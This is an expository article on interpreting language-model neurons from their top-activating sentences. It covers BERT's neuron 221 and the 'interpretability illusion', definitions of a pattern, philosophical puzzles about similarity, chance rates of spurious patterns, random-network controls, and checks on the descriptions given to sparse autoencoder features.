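# Patterns in a neuron's top-activating sentences, and why one neuron can show several

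## Reading a neuron from the sentences that activate it most

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. One of its older methods examines a single neuron at a time. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the network, picks out the sentences on which the neuron takes its highest values, and looks for something they have in common. If most of them are about cooking, the researcher supposes that the neuron has learned to detect cooking. The shared property is called a pattern, and it serves as a proxy for the concept the network has supposedly learned.

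Reading a neuron from its top-activating sentences takes little computation and no labelled data, and the lists of sentences often look convincing. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) at Google Research found clear patterns for most of the neurons they looked at in the language model BERT, but a neuron's pattern often changed when they took the sentences from a different collection of texts.

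### Neurons, activations and directions

A language model turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes on those. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and gives each token a vector. A series of layers then revises these vectors, with each layer updating a token's vector using all the other tokens in the input, to its left and right. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a large corpus of books, mainly to guess hidden words.

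That gives one vector per token, but sorting sentences requires one vector per sentence. Researchers usually use the vector of CLS (for "classification"), a special token at the start of every input that corresponds to no word. By the final layer, this vector contains information from the whole sentence, and Devlin and colleagues use it as a summary when they adapt BERT to classify texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the CLS vector from layer 12 for each of their sentences.

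Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task), because the original training used the vector to help judge whether one passage followed another. Bolukbasi and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They reply that a widely used software library takes the same vector by default, and that their sentences formed coherent clusters when they plotted the vectors. The clusters are decent evidence that the vector carries information about a sentence's content. But they don't show whether any single number in it should track a topic, and the original training gives no strong reason to expect that.

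Each of the 768 positions in the vector is a neuron, and the number a sentence produces there is the neuron's activation on that sentence. Neuron 221 in layer 12 is one fixed position in the output of the final layer. Activations in this layer mostly fall between −1 and 1, so a neuron's activation can be clearly negative or clearly positive.

The literature also uses the word "neuron" in a second sense, and a result about one kind of neuron may not hold for the other. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses it for a unit in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. BERT-base has 3,072 of these units per layer, and under the survey's definition a unit is active only when its value is above zero.

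Geometrically, a sentence is a point in a space with 768 axes, one for each neuron. A direction is any vector in that space. It may run along a single axis, in which case it is a neuron, or it may cut across many of them. To find how far a sentence with vector x lies along a direction v, one takes their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results:

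x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈

For neuron 221, v has a 1 in position 221 and a 0 everywhere else, so the dot product is the neuron's activation. The same calculation works for single neurons and for directions in general.

### From a dataset to ten sentences

The procedure that Bolukbasi and colleagues followed goes like this:

1. Choose a probing dataset, which is the collection of texts that will supply the sentences.
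2. Run every sentence through the model and store its vector. The model itself stays as it is.
3. Take the dot product of each stored vector with the axis of the neuron.
4. Sort the sentences by the result and read the ones at the top.

The k sentences with the highest values are the neuron's top-activating sentences in that dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues read the top ten.

A toy model with three neurons instead of 768 is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probing dataset has four sentences and the model gives them the invented vectors in the table. The last column uses the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which mixes the first and third neurons.

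| Sentence | Vector | Activation of neuron 2 | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe needs two eggs. | (0.1, 0.8, −0.3) | 0.8 | −0.18 |
| Stir in the flour for one minute. | (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| The court rejected the appeal. | (−0.5, −0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.18 |
| My train left at nine. | (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On neuron 2 the order is eggs, flour, train, court. With k = 2, the top-activating sentences are the two about cooking, and a reader would probably write down "cooking". Along v the order is train, flour, court, eggs. The top two both mention a time but otherwise seem to have little in common. The flour sentence appears in both top-two lists and supports a different pattern in each.

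Sorting also puts some sentences at the top of the list even if nothing in the dataset activates the neuron strongly. Without the two cooking sentences, the sentences about the train and the court would top the list for neuron 2, with activations of 0.1 and −0.2. A reader who saw only the sentences couldn't tell that both activations are low for this neuron.

### Where the method came from

The method came to text from image recognition, where it was already familiar by 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues cite several earlier works that interpreted a unit by finding the images that maximise its activation. They write this search as a formula, with the same dot product as above, and also run it along random directions. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the images that scored highest along a random direction seemed to have as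 much in common as those that most activated a single unit, though the researchers judged this by looking at the images. If that is right, a coherent list is not evidence that a particular neuron has a dedicated role in the network.

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick and colleagues (2013) computed the activations of single units on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions by activation and displayed the highest. They deliberately did not average the images, so that different kinds of input to one unit would stay visible. One unit they displayed responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) collected the top K images for each unit in networks for recognising objects and scenes, then worked out which region of each image produced the high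 activation.

Kádár and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, adapted this method to language and called it "top K contexts" after Zhou's top K images. Their networks read image captions one word at a time, so the researchers recorded an activation at every word and looked at the short stretches of text around the highest ones. For one unit, the top 20 stretches, each three words long, all had to do with home electronics, such as laptops, cables and camera parts. Another unit was most active where a word for a vehicle came before a verb of motion. Kádár and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes high activation means importance.

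In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) averaged a unit's activation over all positions in a sentence and retrieved the whole training sentences with the highest averages. In their translation and text classification networks, particular words recurred in the top sentences of some units. One unit's top sentences were mostly about laws and legal protection, and another's were full of "should", "would" and "not". They used these lists to find candidate words, then tested which ones drove the activation.

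In most of this early work, people read the sentences themselves. That has changed since Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 received text samples that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. The researchers scored each description by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it. They did this for all 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Slightly more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in three hundred, got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. The approach still spread quickly, and Feldhus and Kopf list a series of later studies in which a language model writes the explanations.

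Many of those studies describe sparse autoencoder features. These are the units of a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations so that only a few units are active at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron layer into 4,096 features, each with its own direction in activation space. Researchers read a feature as they read a neuron, from the texts that activate it most.

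### Neuron 221

The opening example in Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper shows the problem with this method. They first looked at which of 164,246 questions from Quora most activated neuron 221 in layer 12 of BERT-base. Three of the top questions ask about the meaning of "Angel", which the questioner credits to Eric Clapton, a Johnny Cash song, and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, with a line of its lyric quoted. Someone who saw only this list would conclude that the neuron has to do with songs and what they mean. A more cautious reader might suspect that it responds to the form of the sentences instead, since each asks for the meaning of something and puts its title in quotation marks.

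Bolukbasi and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed the dataset to 58,645 passages from Wikipedia. Questions about songs no longer appeared among the top sentences. One of the new top sentences reports that Everton, the football club, was in talks about a new stadium on a day in June 2006. Another describes an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940, and the third reports that the manager of the band Queen announced a record contract in August 2010. The obvious similarity is that each sentence opens with a full date. Based on these sentences, the neuron would seem to encode historical events, or perhaps just sentences that begin with a date.

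To break the tie, they tried 198,085 sentences from online novels. In one of the top-activating sentences, a woman named Lara pulls out a document that came from somebody's briefcase. In another, the narrator takes a business card from a pocket and holds it out to someone. In the third, a man gets a walkie-talkie out of his coat and speaks into it. All three show characters handling objects or, more narrowly, getting objects out of things, and none involves songs or dates.

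The sentences from Wikipedia and from novels differ from each other as much as either set differs from the Quora questions, even though both are close to the Wikipedia and book text BERT was trained on. The differences therefore can't all be due to Quora questions being unfamiliar to BERT. It is also hard to find a shared feature that explains why all nine sentences activate the neuron so strongly. They all contain a proper name, but so do many sentences in any Wikipedia dataset, and nothing in the example suggests that names cause the high activations. The paper prints only three sentences from each list, so the full lists may well show less consistent patterns than these samples.

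Bolukbasi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in many neurons besides neuron 221. They call it an interpretability illusion, meaning a pattern that looks clear and consistent in one dataset but is missing from the others. Someone who had stopped after the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt the interpretation about songs.

Several accounts of neuron 221 fit the three lists. It may have learned one of the three patterns, while the other two come from the texts. It may respond to several unrelated concepts, as the unit for dog faces and dots seems to. It may respond to a broader property behind all three lists, which takes one form in questions and another in encyclopedia entries or fiction. Or it may not track anything a person would recognise as a concept.

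## What counts as a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues define a pattern as a property shared by a set of sentences. The property may be structural, as when all the sentences have the same length, or lexical, as when they all contain some variant of the phrase "coat of arms". Under this definition, someone who reads neuron 221's top Quora questions could identify the pattern as songs, quoted titles or requests for a meaning.

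Annotators read each list of ten sentences and marked which ones showed a pattern. A pattern counted as shared if it appeared in at least three, so one list can contain several patterns.

The annotators' labels are more varied than the two examples in the definition. Some are structural, such as "very long sentences" and "short fragments separated by commas". Many are topics, such as "nature", "flirtation" or "school districts", which need not involve any particular word or form. The same table includes broad labels, such as "math" and "animals", and narrow ones, such as "Windows 8" and "US southern cities and especially in NC". *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023), a survey of this research, paraphrases the definition as a "single property", but "single" is a restriction only if properties can be counted.

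### Repeated patterns in feed-forward units

The same threshold of three appears in a study of a different model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked at neurons in the second sense of the word, the units inside a feed-forward block. Each unit has a vector of incoming weights, which they call its key, k. When the block receives a vector x, the unit's activation is

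ReLU(x · k)

A unit's activation is the dot product of its input and its key, with negative results replaced by zero, so a key is a direction. The unit then multiplies a second vector, its value, by the activation and adds the result to the block's output.

The model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each, or 65,536 in total, and Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys at random from every layer. The model predicts the next word from the words so far, so they worked with the beginnings of sentences, called prefixes. The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Geva and colleagues computed the activation of all 160 sampled keys on every prefix of every sentence in the training data, which came from Wikipedia, and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation for each key.

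Graduate students in language processing then annotated the lists, one student per key. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three prefixes, described each pattern and noted which prefixes contained it. They also classified each pattern as shallow (such as a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic). A prefix could contain several patterns.

The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, between 65% and 80% of the prefixes belonged to at least one pattern. These numbers depend partly on the rule that a pattern must appear in at least three prefixes. Three is 12% of a list of 25, while Bolukbasi and colleagues required 30%, and a longer list with the same threshold of three leaves more room for small patterns.

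Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes for a key often ended in the same word. One key in layer 1 had prefixes ending in "substitutes", whether the text was about art, the German military or football. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. The prefixes for one key in layer 16 were all about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

Geva and colleagues also tested this difference without using anyone's labels. For each of 1,600 keys, 100 per layer, they took the top 50 prefixes, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as expected if lower keys often depend on the final word. The comparison between layers is more informative than the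 size of the effect, because deleting the last token also changes the word at which the activation is read. The test compares whole layers, so it doesn't confirm any particular pattern that a student wrote down.

The paper prints one annotated list in full, for a key in layer 5, which shows how much the rule leaves to the annotator. Twenty-one of the 25 prefixes end with the word "press", and the student recorded this as a shallow pattern. The student also recorded a semantic pattern, "press/news related", for four prefixes, three of which end with "press" too. But the prefixes ending in "post-game press", "post-match press" and "gaming press" have only the shallow label, although they also seem to be about journalists. A pattern needs at least three prefixes, so the two that end with "switched" don't count as one. Eleven prefixes contain some form of the word "game" or "player", but the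 student recorded no pattern about games.

Under the definition, "games" is a pattern, and a larger one than "press/news related". Leaving it out is still defensible, because several of these prefixes describe a player pressing a button, so a unit that responded only to the word "press" would activate on sentences about games anyway.

### Mined patterns and clusters

Software can find the patterns instead. In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) ran 82 million sentences from six collections through BERT-base. For each of the model's 9,216 neurons, they kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest activation, averaged over each sentence's tokens. A program tagged every word with its part of speech, and the sentences carried metadata such as their source, topic or sentiment. Pattern mining then extracted the words, tags and skip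 n-grams (sequences of words that may have other words in between) that recurred in the 10,000 sentences. The researchers call the result the neuron's linguistic signature.

A pattern is a feature that appears unusually often across the thousands of sentences that most activate a neuron, compared with the whole collection. For one neuron in layer 6, 82.2% of these sentences came from social media, which made up under 3% of the collection, and the frequent words included "lol" and "haha". For another, in layer 3, nouns made up 91.7% of the words, compared with 27.7% overall. Oba and colleagues named it the "Noun neuron", then found "william" and "john" among its frequent words and observed that it responds to people's names. Its sentences are also only about a fifth of the average length. These statistics support at least three labels (nouns, names, short sentences), and the researchers chose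 among them by hand.

Mining makes the search repeatable and makes clear in advance which properties it can find, but it misses any others. A date at the start of a sentence would probably show up in word sequences or tags, but "someone takes an object out of something" probably would not.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts the texts that strongly activate a unit into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept with its own description. One unit of the model GPT-2 XL received three descriptions: numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Bolukbasi and colleagues start with a property and use it to determine which sentences belong to a pattern, whereas PRISM forms the clusters first, and someone still has to find out what property the texts in each one share, if any.

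### Pattern, concept and description

A pattern belongs to the particular sentences in a list. A concept that explains a neuron has to apply to sentences that nobody has collected yet. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers usually define a concept by a piece of text, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather". They define it instead as a function:

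c : X → [0, 1]

X is the set of possible inputs, and c(x) is the probability that the concept is present in input x. If people label the inputs by hand, c(x) is 0 or 1, while a trained model can give estimates in between. Yan and colleagues work with images, but they note that inputs can also be text.

A neuron is a function as well, since it assigns an activation f(x) to every input. Explaining a neuron then means searching a set C of candidate concepts for the one most similar to it:

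ĉ = the c in C with the highest sim(f, c)

Here sim measures agreement between the neuron and the concept. One way to compute it is to convert activations to 0s and 1s with a cut-off, then take the proportion of inputs on which the two match.

Neuron 221 illustrates the difference between a pattern and a concept. The table applies three candidate concepts to six questions. The first three questions are the ones from the Quora dataset that activate the neuron most, the fourth is another from the same dataset, and the last two are invented.

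| Question | Quotes a title | Is about a song | Asks for a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "Angel" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meaning of "King of the Hill" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meaning of "Mad World" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What inspired the TV show "Skins"? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who wrote the French national anthem? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What does photosynthesis mean? | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three columns are identical on the top questions, so the list supports all three concepts equally well. The columns differ only on questions outside the list. Going from a pattern to a concept requires extending a column from a few sentences to every possible sentence, and those few sentences don't determine how to extend it.

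A written description is only the wording someone uses for a pattern or a concept. People can word the same function differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, for example, wrote both "military moves" and "military maneuvers", which would fit nearly the same sentences. One wording can also stand for different functions, since two people who both write "music" may disagree about whether a question about concert tickets counts.

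### Why any ten sentences have something in common

A more basic problem with the definition, taken literally, is that every set of sentences shares some property. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) raised this issue for similarity in general. Defining similar things as those with many properties in common requires settling what counts as a property, which he thought an unpromising task. Things can be grouped into sets in any combination, so any two things belong together in any number of sets.

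In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Nelson Goodman turned this into a calculation. Suppose that every class of things corresponds to a property and that the world contains n things. A class containing both a and b can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes. This number is the same for every pair, so by this count no two things are more alike than any other two. In a world of three things, for example, each pair shares exactly two properties: belonging to the class of just those two, and belonging to the class of all three.

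By the same calculation, any ten sentences in a dataset of N sentences have 2^(N−10) classes in common. For the 164,246 Quora questions, that is 2^164,236 classes, whether the ten are a neuron's top-activating questions or chosen at random.

Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result in 1969 for predicates, which are phrases like "is white" that are true of some things and false of others. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several ways to escape this conclusion. One is to accept fewer properties. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or" and "not". Blumson argues that Armstrong's view leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two things resemble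 each other at all. Blumson instead keeps all the properties and gives more weight to those that are natural or important.

Goodman had also considered importance, but doubted that it could settle which things are most alike, because it changes with the context and with people's interests. At an airport check-in desk, for example, which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot is concerned with their weight and the passengers with their destinations.

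Nobody who reads a list of sentences considers arbitrary classes. People look for topics, words and grammatical forms, which excludes almost everything in Goodman's count, and the method would be useless without that restriction. But the selection then depends on the reader. A linguist might write "nested quotes" for neuron 221 where a music journalist would write "songs". Yan and colleagues make the selection explicit by assuming that C is a finite set of candidates. The search then has a definite answer, but it can only be the best candidate in the set.

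In another of Goodman's examples, one disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Sentences in a cluster can be alike in this way too, each resembling several others with no property common to the whole group. So the impression that the sentences in a list are alike is not enough to establish a pattern. Someone has to name the property and mark the sentences that have it, as the annotators did in both studies, and a cluster needs the same check.

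### Conditions that would make the definition usable

Some properties are so common that they would qualify in almost any list. The word "the" will often appear in at least three of ten English sentences, whichever neuron produced the list. Automatic mining runs into this directly: for one BERT neuron that favours short sentences, the most frequent word sequences that Oba and colleagues found include "of the". They used relative frequency to find the sequences specific to a neuron. The definition needs a similar comparison, so that a property counts as a pattern only if

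(share of top-activating sentences with the property) > (share of the whole dataset with the property)

The inequality rules out "is a question" as a pattern for neuron 221 in Quora, because every text there is a question. If the list came from Wikipedia, the same property would be worth recording. The inequality doesn't determine how large the difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, which is a statistical question.

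Compound properties are hard to count. "A question about a song with nested quotes" could be one pattern or three, or one or two if "question" is removed. The annotators had no fixed way of labeling such properties. Their labels for Quora lists include "music" and "containing quoted subjects", but also "quoted songs", which combines the two. Geva and colleagues give a key the compound label "Military, ends with 'base'/'bases'", yet they list two patterns for the "press" key. When Bolukbasi and colleagues counted each neuron's distinct patterns, they grouped semantically equivalent annotations. Under that rule, "military moves" and "military maneuvers" count as one pattern, but it is less clear whether to group "war" with "military conflict", or "music" with "quoted songs".

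Blumson would not count being triangular and being trilateral as two similarities between shapes, because whatever has one must have the other. "Quotes a title" and "is about a song" are different, since a sentence can have one property without the other. If they occur in exactly the same sentences of a list, it makes sense to record one compound pattern provisionally and then look for sentences that have only one of the properties, or write some if the dataset has none. If the "Skins" question activates neuron 221 strongly and an unquoted question about a song doesn't, the quotation marks matter and the song was incidental. The opposite result would suggest that the song matters instead. If both activations are low, the neuron may need the combination, and if both are high, it is better to record two patterns.

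"Either A or B" properties are more troublesome, because counting them as patterns can make the interpretability illusion disappear by definition. All nine sentences printed for neuron 221 have the property "asks about a song, or opens with a date, or shows someone getting an object out". If that counts as a pattern, the neuron shows the same pattern in all three datasets.

Goodman's best-known puzzle concerns a property of this kind, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* defines a thing as grue if people observe it before some time t and find it green, or if they don't observe it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both labels, but they lead to opposite predictions about emeralds examined later. The label for neuron 221 has a similar structure, with one clause for each dataset that someone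 happened to try.

Banning the word "or" from descriptions of patterns wouldn't help. As Blumson points out, "is Czechoslovakian" is equivalent to "is Czech or is Slovakian" but doesn't contain "or". Ordinary categories also cover mixed cases. For example, "home electronics", the pattern for one unit that Kádár and colleagues studied, includes both laptops and camera parts. And a neuron may really respond to two unrelated things, as the image unit for dog faces and arrays of dots seems to.

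A better test is whether the label leads to predictions about cases that nobody used to make it. From "home electronics", a researcher can predict that headphones should activate the unit too, and then check. "Dog faces or arrays of dots" leads only to predictions of more dog faces and more dots, so the researcher loses nothing by recording two patterns, which makes it clear that the unit responds to both. By this test, neuron 221 has three patterns, unless someone finds a broader property that also predicts its top sentences in a fourth dataset.

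## When a shared pattern is evidence of a learned concept

Bolukbasi and colleagues started out with the expectation that a pattern in a neuron's top-activating sentences would indicate what the neuron had learned to detect. Written out as an argument, this expectation has four premises:

1. The top-activating sentences share a property F.
2. They would be unlikely to share F by chance.
3. F itself raises the neuron's activation, and not something that tends to accompany F.
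4. The top-activating sentences represent the neuron's behaviour in general.

The conclusion is that the neuron has learned F.

An annotator can check the first premise by reading the list. The last premise depends on the dataset and on how researchers select sentences from it. This premise fails for neuron 221, because nobody could have predicted the dates in its Wikipedia list from the song titles in its Quora list. The premises about chance and about what raises the activation can fail even within a single dataset.

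### How often chance produces a pattern

The following calculation is an illustration with invented frequencies. Suppose that 5% of the sentences in a dataset are about music and that someone draws ten at random. The probability that at least three are about music is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.012

The subtracted terms are the probabilities of drawing no music sentences, exactly one, and exactly two. A random list therefore passes the three-of-ten rule for music 1.2% of the time. Geva and colleagues used the same threshold of three with 25 sentences, and a random list passes that rule 12.7% of the time. The table gives the corresponding probabilities for rarer and more common properties, and for a stricter threshold.

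| Share of the dataset with the property | At least 3 of 10 | At least 3 of 25 | At least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | under 0.000001% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 12.7% | 0.000008% |
| 20% | 32% | 90% | 0.09% |

A probability of 1.2% sounds reassuring, but annotators don't open a list to check for music. They look for anything the sentences have in common. Suppose they would recognise 100 properties, each present in 5% of sentences and independent of the others. The probability that at least one of them passes the three-of-ten rule in a random list is

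1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69

So about 69% of random lists would contain a pattern. Nearly every random list of 25 would contain at least one, with an average of 12.7.

Real properties aren't independent. For example, questions about songs often quote a title, so those two patterns tend to appear together. This overlap lowers the probability that a list contains at least one pattern, but it doesn't change the average number of patterns per list. But people can probably recognise far more than 100 properties, and some will be much more common than 5%.

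A pattern's strength therefore matters more than whether it passes the threshold. If the rule required five sentences out of ten, only 0.6% of random lists would pass for at least one of the 100 properties. Chance can't plausibly explain the recurring final word in the list that Geva and colleagues printed for the "press" key. The "press/news related" pattern in the same list is much weaker, with only four prefixes. If 5% of all prefixes were related to news, 3.4% of random lists of 25 would contain at least four of them. That figure doesn't account for other patterns the student might have noticed.

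Nobody knows how many properties a reader would recognise, so the best check is to give annotators lists of random sentences mixed in with the lists of top-activating ones, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

### The same scores from untrained networks

Comparing a neuron's top-activating sentences with random sentences is a fairly weak test of whether their shared pattern reflects a learned concept. If a model gives similar vectors to similar sentences, the sentences that score highest along any direction will tend to resemble each other, and random directions in BERT do produce patterns. A comparison with an untrained network is a stricter test.

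*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked in each layer for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance test.

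A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, just as a stricter threshold removes most chance patterns. But the paper also describes effects that are large compared with chance, yet no larger than in a randomised network. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model to see how much of the finding remains.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoder features. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the originals and the copies. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. To score the description, a model read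 texts with some tokens marked and used only the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained original. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when the token was repeated. Scores in this control were close to chance.

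One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still receives the same vector whenever the word "press" occurs, and its layers don't erase all trace of it. A feature can therefore respond reliably to a single word even if the network has learned nothing about it. Consistent with this, the features of the random copies tended to activate on only one token or a few. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers only in the trained models.

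For such a feature, the pattern isn't due to chance, and the word does raise the activation, but the network didn't learn the pattern. Showing that a pattern reflects a learned concept therefore requires a comparison with an untrained network, particularly when the pattern is a recurring word.

The result was weaker in the smallest Pythia models, where features from random copies scored noticeably worse than those from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that a trained model's features reflect learned computation, not that those features are meaningless. The finding is also weaker evidence about neurons than about features, because the sparse autoencoder is trained even when the network is random, and it may find word-specific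 directions that don't line up with any of the network's neurons.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Even if the pattern is real and the network is trained, the neuron may respond to something other than F. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates only on pets. Of six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it activates on the first three. The table compares four possible descriptions of the neuron. The last column gives the number of images that both have the property and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

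| Description | Share of activating images that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron (precision) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who reads only top-activating examples can estimate only the recall column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". The bear, the monkey and the flamingo would rule out "animal", but none of them appear in the list.

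Oikarinen and colleagues think most descriptions that fail in practice are too generic or too specific. A description is too generic if it fits every highly activating input but also fits many inputs that leave the neuron inactive, as "animals" does for a neuron that activates only on dogs. "Black cat" is too specific for a neuron that activates on all cats. A description of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is also too specific if it mentions only one of them.

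All of a neuron's top examples can share a pattern that poorly predicts when the neuron activates. In an invented dataset of 10,000 questions, 500 are about songs. A neuron activates strongly on 20 questions, all about songs whose titles are in quotation marks. Its top ten questions are all about songs, which would almost never happen by chance. But the neuron stays inactive on the other 480 questions about songs, so someone who predicted from the description "songs" that it would activate on all 500 would be right about only 4% of them.

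Oikarinen and colleagues built two sanity checks from these failures. They used neurons with a correct or best available concept, and labeled inputs by whether that concept was present. In one check, they deleted about half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too specific. In the other, they added about as many false positive labels as there were true ones to imitate a description that is too generic. A sound measure of fit should give a lower score in both checks. They tested 18 measures. To pass, a measure's score had to drop for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the checks.

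Only five measures passed, including correlation and the overlap measure in the table. Adding false labels never lowered recall. Correlation detected the false labels for 99.9% of neurons when inputs were sampled evenly. It failed when half of the inputs came from the top of the neuron's range and half were random, detecting the false labels for only 60% of neurons. Bills and colleagues had used this mixed sampling to score GPT-4's descriptions. The mixed sample has too many highly activating inputs, which makes correlation behave more like recall.

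The researchers also tested how well different measures identify the right description for neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. Recall is therefore still useful, and a list of top-activating examples often suggests the right description. The better measures take more work, because a person or program has to label inputs across the dataset and not only the top ten.

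*SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a language model's sparse autoencoder feature that had been described as "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The description was true of the examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb. Another feature's existing description mentioned web development instructions, but the feature responded to code in the programming language Dart.

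### New texts that resemble the old ones

When a feature fails to activate on texts that fit its description, the problem may be in the description or in the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. They collected 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

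They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B. They then removed features that were too rare or that no longer responded to their own examples once those examples were shortened, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automated test. For 82 of the 1,347, at most half of the new texts activated the feature, and for 23 of those 82, at most a fifth did.

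Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts had failed to match the pattern in the examples. They showed people a feature's examples alongside one other text, without revealing where it came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, people judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. So people mostly couldn't see in the examples what the feature was responding to.

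These failures affect about 6% of the well-scored features, so most of the patterns also held for new texts. But the filtering removed almost four-fifths of the sample and, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, probably favoured simple features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is that a general feature can stay inactive where a more specific one activates. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because another feature does.

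### One label for many features

Saying "this neuron has learned F" also suggests that F distinguishes the neuron from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often labels fail to do this, using 722 features from two language models that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns", but their notes show differences between these features. For example, one was active in algebra, and others in scientific texts or in several languages.

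McCann also measures this in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

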